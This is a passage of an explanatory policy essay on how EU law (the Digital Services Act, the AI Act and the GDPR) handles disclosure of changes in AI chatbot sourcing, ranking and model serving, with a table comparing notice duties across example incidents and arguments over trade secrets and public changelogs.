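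Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including the effect on publishers. They say it is unsettled whether the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations never use it. One argument for including answers given without a search is that the Act also requires companies to assess "related systems".

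Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The fourth paragraph lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study risks of this kind. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers. The twelfth paragraph allows a wider group to collect data publicly accessible on the service. This provision is simple to apply to a public feed, but ChatGPT generates its answers privately for each user, so regulators may have to decide what "publicly accessible" means for ChatGPT.

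These rules could reveal the cause of a future fall like Reddit's, but slowly. Companies assess their risks once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and they publish the results after an audit. A researcher with access to internal data might learn whether a supplier, a licence or a spam filter had caused the fall, but users would still receive no notice on the day it happened.

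The duties also apply to few services. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated platforms and search engines. Grokipedia, with an estimated 6.7 million visits worldwide in June, was far below the threshold.

### Incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but defines them by their consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The reports go to authorities, not users.

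Article 73 applies this duty to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and normally allows at most 15 days. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. In June 2026 Parliament approved amendments to the Act, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes as simplification measures. They postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

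Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A large leak of personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights law. Worse answers or a missing source would count as a serious incident only if they led to one of the listed harms, and that link would be hard to prove.

| Event | GDPR | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
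|---|---|---|---|
| A user's personal data appears in another user's answer | Notice to the authority if there is a risk, and to the person if the risk is high | No separate notice | Possibly a report |
| Reddit's links nearly disappear from ChatGPT | None | Risk assessment and researcher access from January 2027, but no notice | None |
| Grokipedia stops updating | No breach notice | None at its size | None |
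| A serving fault makes Claude's answers worse | None | None | None without serious harm |
| ChatGPT cites planted news sites | None | Risk assessment must consider manipulation | None without serious harm |

A company can therefore have a legal duty to act within days if one stranger sees a billing address, but it has no such duty when the sources of millions of answers change. The rules differ because a leak harms identifiable people, who can cancel a card or change a password once they know. Nobody can name the victims of a change in ranking, or say with confidence that there were any. This explanation fits the frozen encyclopedia less well, because people with false biographies were identifiable and thought that someone was reviewing their corrections. The GDPR may give them a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but they have to assert it themselves.

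### The dispute over disclosure

Companies object that explaining their ranking helps manipulators. The objection is reasonable, because a marketer who learns that ChatGPT searches particular sites by name will try to get onto those sites. The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation already addresses this concern. It requires search engines to describe their main ranking parameters but exempts information that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating results. The Commission has proposed repealing the regulation, although a Council of the EU (2026) compromise text would keep some of its articles.

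But a company can publish results without publishing its method. A monthly table of the most-cited sites would show a fall like Reddit's, and spammers would learn little from it that they couldn't buy from a tracking firm. It would also cover real users' questions, whereas tracking firms have to invent their prompts. The table would not explain the fall. The DSA's researcher access seems better suited to that, since the explanation doesn't have to be public.

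Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A company may have spent years developing its ranking system, and disclosing its suppliers' names can weaken its position in negotiations. Under Article 40, it can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose confidential information, but it has to propose another way to provide the data. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing only that something changed. A developer who knows that a hosted model changed on 29 January can rerun the relevant tests without learning anything about how the provider built it.

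Others doubt that anyone would read the notices, which is a good argument against sending routine ones to all users. Hardly anyone opens the links under an AI summary, and a warning about every software update would soon train people to ignore the important ones. A public log, however, needs only a few attentive readers. Anthropic's one-paragraph disclosure of the limits on Claude Fable 5 drew objections within hours. When Chauvin and colleagues detected eight changes in early 2026, the provider Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The log also offered a possible explanation for two changes at other providers.

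A changelog can list only what a company knows about its changes. If Anthropic had announced the routine load-balancing change it made on 29 August 2025, users who saw worse answers that day could have matched their complaints to the date. But Anthropic could not have told them that the change was sending their requests to the wrong servers, because its engineers did not yet know.
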